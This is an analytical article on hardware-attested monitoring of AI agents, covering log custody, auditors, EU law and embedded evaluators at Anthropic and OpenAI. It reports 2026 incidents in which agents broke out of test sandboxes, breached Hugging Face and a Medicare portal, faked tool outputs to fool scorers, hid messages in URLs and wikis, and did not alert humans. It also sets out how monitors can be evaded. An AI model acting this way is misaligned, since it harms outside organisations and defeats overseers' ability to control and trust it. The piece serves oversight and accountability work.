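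The researchers ran the first two tests on a T4, an older, smaller GPU, and the last two on an H100. The matrix puzzle uses the GPU's tensor cores, which perform most of a language model's arithmetic, so it is the test that most directly checks whether someone is running such a model.

The memory test has the clearest result. It fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data, which leaves little room for anything else. When Qwen2.5-72B, a model too large for the remaining space, ran at the same time, some of the data moved to the host's memory and the answers became visibly slower. The difference between GPU and host memory remained clear when the test ran remotely.

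The other three tests run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test runs only at random moments and had almost no effect on power or speed over ten minutes. But an honest owner would have to give up three quarters of the 80 gigabytes of memory that an H100 typically has. That may be acceptable for a GPU meant to be idle, but hardly for one that serves a large model all day.

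Random timing also leaves gaps. The challenges came at intervals of up to two minutes, or about once a minute on average, so an owner who moved the data out for only six seconds would face a challenge about one time in ten.

Monfared and colleagues do not set formal thresholds or measure how often their tests would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one. They present the results as statistical signals and leave it to later work to study how an adversary would adapt. A late answer shows only that the GPU was busy or its memory was full, not which model it was running or what an agent did with the output, so the tests would be almost useless for investigating the 40-megabyte upload.

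Checks that rely on the speed of the hardware could be more useful against an operator who runs an undeclared model on GPUs whose traffic never crosses a DPU. Attested telemetry relies on the vendor's keys, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### What survives each kind of adversary

The table below assumes a stronger system than NVIDIA has documented, one in which an attested key signs every record and someone outside the operator's organisation regularly receives the root of the log.

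| Adversary | What attested telemetry still shows | What the adversary can hide or falsify | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving agent without control of the host | Its traffic through the card, and the processes that Argus catches | Short-lived processes and its reasons; it can also plant text in the log | The runtime's log, and fixed rules for untrusted text |
| Agent with full control of the host | Its traffic through the card, and records made before the takeover | Process lists, command results and the runtime's later entries | Switch counts, and the model server's log |
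| Dishonest operator | Which approved software signed a record, and whether records changed after an outsider received the root | Traffic sent around the card, weak rules, and records withheld from investigators | An outside verifier, the model supplier's log, and GPU timing tests |
| Person with physical access who has extracted the card's key | Records covered by a root that left the site before the theft | Any later record from that card, and its attestation | A witness at another site, and replacement of the card |
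| Dishonest vendor | That the card runs firmware the vendor signed, and that stored records have not changed | Anything that the firmware records or omits, and the identity of the card | Equipment from another maker, and independent inspection of the firmware |

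## Who controls the keys, the rules and the records

Cryptography can show that a record came from a particular card, but people still decide which cards count as genuine, what the monitor should look for and who sees the results. In a typical deployment of NVIDIA's design, the operator would make most of these decisions.

| Power | Usual holder | How the holder could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the device | NVIDIA | Vouch for a card that is not genuine |
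| Setting reference values | NVIDIA for firmware, the operator for the monitoring software | Approve a version that skips certain events |
| Writing the conduct rules | Operator | Permit conduct that outsiders would object to |
| Storing the log | Operator | Delete it, withhold it or keep it too briefly |
| Reading the log | Operator's security staff | Ignore an alert, or tell nobody about it |

An operator can conceal a lot without breaking any cryptography. The configuration file NVIDIA describes for Argus lets the operator turn off individual event types and filter out processes in containers, where many agents run. The file also sets the maximum size of each log file and how many old files the card keeps.

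If the card keeps ten files of 100 megabytes and Argus writes 100 2-kilobyte records a second (invented figures), the files would fill in about 83 minutes and the oldest records would then start to disappear. Without a copy elsewhere, the record from 14:02 would be gone by 15:30. An investigator might never learn whether someone chose those limits to save space or to hide something.

### What an auditor can conclude from the operator's log

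Suppose the operator holds the last four powers and gives an outside auditor a log in which Tower blocked the coding agent's 40-megabyte upload. Suppose also that an attested key signs every record, which NVIDIA has not documented. The auditor can follow the certificates to NVIDIA and conclude that a genuine card signed the record. The quote also contains a hash of the monitoring software.

That hash is of little use if the expected value comes only from the operator's list. An operator could build a monitor that ignores one destination, add its hash to the list and pass the check. To rule this out, the auditor would have to build the approved software from its source code and hash the result, or get the expected value from someone the operator doesn't control.

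The auditor also cannot conclude that the log is complete. The operator may have other servers that the log doesn't cover, or may have withheld the last hour of records. If the log contains no successful uploads, the auditor can report only that the supplied records show none. A record that embarrasses the operator is better evidence than a log that shows no problems, because the operator has little reason to invent it.

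The auditor can ask for the rules in force when a recorded decision was made and check whether they would have produced it. But to judge whether those rules were sensible, the auditor needs a standard that the operator didn't write.

### Three ways to keep the evidence

Now suppose the upload succeeded at 14:02. At 14:10 the operator discovers that it contained customer data and decides to hide it.

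If the operator holds all the records, it can withhold the log or delete the latest entries. If it also controls the monitor's key, it can sign a new version that omits the upload. This arrangement helps against a misbehaving agent or an intruder in the storage system, but gives outsiders little protection against the operator.

If the monitor published the log's root outside the company at 14:03, a log rewritten after that would not match the published root. The operator could still claim that a disk failure had destroyed the records. An auditor could then prove that records were missing, but not what they contained.

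If an outside evaluator receives each record as the card writes it, the evaluator already has the evidence by 14:10. To hide the upload, the operator would have had to stop the card from recording it.

| Concealment | Operator keeps everything | Root published outside | Evaluator receives records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a record later | Possible with the monitor's key | Detectable after publication | Detectable, because the evaluator has the original |
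| Showing readers different logs | Possible with the monitor's key | Detectable if readers check the root | Detectable if readers check with the evaluator |
| Destroying or withholding records | Possible | The loss is detectable, but the contents are gone | Ruled out for records already sent |
| Running a monitor that skips events | Possible | Possible | Detectable if the evaluator checks the card against its own reference values |
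| Writing lenient rules | Possible | Possible | Possible, though the evaluator can see what they allowed if the monitor records it |
| Sending traffic around the card | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A published root also lets an auditor look for destroyed records without reading the whole log. Once the root is public, the auditor picks positions in the log at random, and the operator must produce each record with proof that it belongs there. If a share *m* of the records is missing and the auditor asks for *s* of them, the chance of finding a gap is about

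1 − (1 − *m*)^*s*.

If 300 records are missing from a million, a random sample of 1,000 has a 26% chance of finding a gap, and a sample of 10,000 has a 95% chance. If only one record is missing, random sampling would probably not find it, so the auditor should also ask for records from around the time of any known incident.

### One vendor for the agent's hardware and its monitor

NVIDIA sells the processors that run the agent and the BlueField card that monitors it, and it certifies the card. The isolation it claims for BlueField is therefore between two of its own processors. NVIDIA's conflict of interest differs from the operator's because it has no obvious reason to hide a customer's upload. But it does have a reason to play down a flaw in its own processors or monitoring software, and customers would depend heavily on NVIDIA to tell them about one.

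Supporters of open formats have a partial answer. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, which contributed the TRACE format to the Linux Foundation, argues that runtime evidence works as a standard only if it is "not controlled by the vendor producing it". An open format would let a customer or regulator choose a verifier with no ties to NVIDIA and read records from several makers' equipment with the same tools.

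This would weaken NVIDIA's control over how evidence is checked, but NVIDIA would still certify the cards. An independent verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer's certificate, and would probably use the manufacturer's reference values for firmware too. TRACE's developers include AMD and Intel, whose processors would sign much of the evidence, so each chip maker would still be certifying its own chips even if control of the format were neutral.

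Independent checkers may also need to verify records years after the event. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, warns that evidence can become untrustworthy as cryptography advances. Her institute is contributing signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, so that records stay trustworthy for as long as an organisation keeps them.

### The privacy cost

Any monitor that can catch the theft of a document may also expose the document's contents. NVIDIA claims that Argus reads only kernel structures, but Argus still records command lines and file names. A command such as `python summarise.py smith_diagnosis.pdf` therefore reveals something about a patient even if Argus reads nothing from the document.

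Argus also has to run in a privileged mode that lets it read all of the host's memory. NVIDIA's claim about what Argus extracts therefore applies to the approved version, and a modified version could take much more. If attestation covered Argus, a customer could check which version the card runs.

Tower's access is broader because the requests it decrypts can contain whole prompts, documents and access keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, so a leaked key could expose more than one agent's work.

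An operator can limit who reads this material. The engineer on duty might see only destinations and sizes, and need a colleague's approval to open a prompt. Removing secrets before Tower writes the record is safer still, because later redaction may miss copies in backups. The log could also replace some content with a hash that includes a secret random value, so that nobody can recover short texts by guessing.

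| Item | What the log could keep | What an investigator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | A label for the key | Identify the account that the agent used |
| Uploaded document | Its size and hash | Check whether it matches a suspected file |
| Prompt | Its hash, plus an encrypted copy for 30 days | Read the prompt if the right people approve in time |
| Destination | The full address | See where the data went |

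Each choice loses some evidence. A document's hash would not help if the agent had compressed the file before sending it. The encrypted prompts are more flexible. An outside evaluator could hold the key, so that the operator stores text it cannot read. If the log's chain covers only the hashes, the operator can also delete a prompt without breaking the chain when privacy law requires deletion.

### What the law requires

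The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that sorts job applications would probably qualify, but one that repairs software builds normally would not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

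None of the three articles requires hardware attestation, signed records or a hash chain, so a company could apparently comply with an ordinary log on the host. Six months of records at the rate in the earlier example would take up about 3.2 terabytes, and hashes alone about 51 gigabytes. But a company that kept only hashes would probably not comply, because nobody could trace an event from them.

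These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Illinois takes another approach in SB 315, which requires independent audits. An audit requirement does not by itself require a company to sign its records in hardware.

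Even a perfect record might not settle who is responsible for an agent's conduct. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. They note that the EU AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it.

### What came of the promised evaluators

AI developers run agents on their own systems, write the agents' rules and keep the logs, so outsiders face the auditor's problem there too. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Later that month, executives of six companies, including NVIDIA, signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but that evaluators still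 have no uniform rules to follow.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to the redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

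According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic itself chose METR.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the first evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators in this role should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such evaluations.

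OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them have fairly specific assignments:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | One training run at first |
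| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The fourth, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine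 discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not met its September pledge.

The rules on publication seem to have improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo still cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

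Apollo will test, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To do so, it needs to know whether OpenAI's logs would have captured such an attempt. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that evaluators will receive hardware-signed records directly. Evaluators have gained some access to the evidence, but the developers still store it and choose how to record it.

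GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that cover the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. OpenAI's brief pilots fall far short of that. Outside investigators with better access would also need more capacity to use it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

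## What hardware records would have added in the 2026 incidents

Several times in 2026, AI agents reached systems on the internet that their developers had not authorised them to use. Four documented cases involved agents running on OpenAI or Anthropic models and happened during the developer's own training or testing.

| Incident | When it happened | What the developer did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
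| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July | 8 days from the first breach |
| Access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI found it on 11 August and told Australia on 10 September | 54 days to find, 84 to notify |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests | Tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks from the earliest tests to disclosure |
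| Training run that contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the run and had reported it by 25 September | At most 5 days to the report |

OpenAI's technical report on the first case mentions no hardware-signed records. Any claim about what such records would have added, in that case or the others, is therefore an inference from the published accounts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

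OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead communicated on an improvised message board inside a shared service that supplied software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

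In this round of tests, the agents first reached the public internet on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. MyJoyOnline reports that Hugging Face took three days to discover them. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the first outside connection.

That alarm concerned unusual account activity around the package service, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The connection became clear the next day from two companies' records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

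OpenAI had received earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
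| 5 July | After the package service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |

The first of these warnings came more than six weeks before the breach. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but OpenAI says in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it, or of its importance.

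### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

METR worked mainly from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its container had reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed those times and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions.

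In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the record of their own tool calls, for instance by making a command appear to return output that it had not. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This appears to conflict with METR's finding of substituted outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent edited an entry after the system had stored it, or if its graders and monitors use other logs. Even then, the substituted outputs could have misled someone reading those transcripts.

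The agents also misled Hugging Face. One proposed a malicious change to private code and labelled it a temporary diagnostic. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but none alerted a person. METR scanned all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

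### What a DPU would have recorded

The agents reached the internet through the package service, which they had permission to use. A DPU on an agent's server would therefore have logged requests to an approved internal address. If the DPU decrypted those requests, its log would also have contained the text of the agents' messages. OpenAI would have needed another DPU on the server that ran the package service to record the outside destinations. With both DPUs, the first record of an outside connection would have dated from 8 July, three days before the breach.

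A simple rule against unapproved outside addresses would probably have flagged that connection. OpenAI already enforced such a rule on the agents' direct route, where it stopped one of them on 9 July. The indirect route through the package service was harder to restrict because such a service has to contact some outside addresses. The operator would have to list those and block the rest.

Much of the attack took place outside OpenAI's network. The agents took over a cloud machine that another company's customer was renting, worked from there, and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's DPUs could have recorded the instructions leaving its network, but not everything that happened afterward.

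The false tool results would probably have appeared in the DPU's records too, because they came from the host. Memory introspection might have detected the program that substituted them, if it was running during a scan. A mismatch between records would be a better clue, such as a transcript showing a harmless command while the DPU logged a large upload.

On 19 July, agents that already controlled a host in OpenAI's cloud environment read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This strengthens the case for a separate recorder, although OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials. A DPU would have been safer only if OpenAI had kept the DPU's passwords somewhere else. In a public cloud, the cloud company normally controls the DPUs, so OpenAI might also have needed that company's help to run a monitor on them.

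For outsiders, signed records would have settled only whether the evidence they received was complete and unaltered. METR writes that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, meaning that the company gave its word. METR noticed no sign of redaction. It was less sure about the message board, because OpenAI copied the contents on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator access to the package service. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the contents but could not exclude it. If OpenAI had published the root of a signed log each day, METR could have checked the copies against it.

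Signatures would not have widened the investigation, which OpenAI limited to 26 June through 13 July. That period left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Outsiders already had good reason to believe OpenAI on the main facts, because its account was embarrassing and Hugging Face had independent evidence.

### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an agent to research public medical spending in Australia. A statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, blocked access to some information, and the agent got around the restriction. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June (19 June in Australia).

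OpenAI found the access on 11 August, 54 days later. It had begun a review of its agents' past conduct after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the evidence was in records OpenAI already had.

Another 30 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it was sent. Australia had not detected the access on its own. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

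OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The quoted passages do not show whether the agent admitted any of this in its answer to the research question.

A monitor on the network path would almost certainly have recorded the agent's requests and the portal's replies. A rule based on addresses would not have flagged this traffic, because the portal is public and the agent had a legitimate reason to visit it. A filter that checks requests for signs of attack might have. An operator could also write a rule to flag agents that obtain something after a site has refused them, but websites refuse requests for many innocent reasons, such as an expired link, so that rule would probably raise many false alarms.

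Attestation could have helped outsiders most in this case. Any data the agent took had to travel back to OpenAI, so a signed record of every reply would have shown the maximum amount it could have taken. Hashes of the replies would have let Services Australia compare them with its own files. The Australian government could then have checked the claim about patient records without relying entirely on OpenAI's review, provided that the DPU covered every route back.

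The records would also have had to survive until August, so OpenAI would have needed to keep copies somewhere other than the card.

### Anthropic's tests and the September training run

Three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, breached three real organisations during security evaluations that the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

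If the tests ran on servers behind a DPU, it could have recorded the connections to those organisations and the publication of the software, but not the 15 later infections, which would have happened on other people's machines. Whether the DPU's rules would have flagged anything depends on who wrote them. If Anthropic's staff had copied the test's mistaken settings into the rules, the monitor would have allowed the same traffic. A separate list of the machines the test was supposed to attack would have given the monitor an independent record to check the traffic against.

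Attestation would not have exposed that mistake, but it might have helped the three organisations confirm which of their systems the models had reached.

OpenAI's September case is simpler. During a training run on 20 September, an agent bypassed a restriction on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The question had to leave OpenAI's network, so a DPU on that route could have recorded it, and a rule that allowed only approved addresses should have flagged it. OpenAI reported the incident within five days, so attestation would mainly have helped someone check whether other agents had done the same.

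| Incident | Would a monitor on the network path have recorded it? (inference) | Would a rule known beforehand have flagged it? (inference) | Would attestation have changed what outsiders could believe? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mostly, if it also covered the package service | Yes, a ban on unapproved addresses | Somewhat, about edits and missing records |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Probably not, unless it examined the requests' contents | Yes, about what data the agent took |
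| Anthropic's tests | Probably, up to the edge of Anthropic's network | Only if it was independent of the mistaken settings | A little, about the extent of the breaches |
| September training run | Yes, if the route crossed a DPU | Yes, a ban on unapproved addresses | A little, about whether it was the only case |

### What outside observers found

Some of OpenAI's agents left evidence in public. Fortune (2026) reports that they spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board. The Nightingale researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there, some with advice on cheating and avoiding human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of investigators later found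 more than ten other websites the agents had used this way.

About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, so it is weak evidence of who made an edit. Signed traffic records from OpenAI's servers could have confirmed which edits came from its agents.

The agents were not allowed to post on the web during the test. A rule that let them only fetch pages would have blocked ordinary edits, but not every message. OpenAI found that some agents in training had communicated by writing notes into the web addresses they requested, and these requests can look like ordinary page requests.

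The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar conduct by monitoring agents more closely. In July it observed 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 10 of them. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that one of them created fake online identities.

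Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. At that rate, about 89% of the monitor's alerts would be correct, compared with under 1% in the earlier example of a million sessions. Security tests probably provoke more of this conduct than routine work does, so the 8% may not apply elsewhere. But developers could probably investigate every alert from such tests.

### Why better records would not have been enough

Missing or false records caused only some of the trouble in these cases. The gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts slowed METR's work and made its conclusions less certain, and a DPU could have filled some of those gaps. But the gaps did not delay OpenAI's response, because its staff had found evidence of misconduct before METR began.

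OpenAI had the evidence in the Medicare incident for 54 days before anyone noticed it, which accounts for most of the delay. A second set of records from a DPU would have given OpenAI more to review, and would have shortened the delay only if a rule had picked out the right entry. Better detection would not have shortened the next 30 days, since OpenAI already knew about the incident.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff read the records correctly but let the test continue. They seem to have misjudged what a security test could be allowed to do. The technical limits were also looser than the intended ones. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the package service, which let them build the first message board without breaking into anything. A DPU checking that login would have found it valid and, because the agents shared it, would have had trouble telling them apart.

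OpenAI's planned changes mainly concern how it reads agents' records and responds to alerts. It is extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, which had focused on internal coding, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, although the company built the monitor and made this judgment in hindsight. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Had that rule applied on 27 June, the test might have stopped two weeks before the breach.

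The plan also includes tighter network controls and more sensors on the hosts. These sensors should catch activity that never crosses the network, but they would be vulnerable to any agent that took over a host, as some agents did in July.
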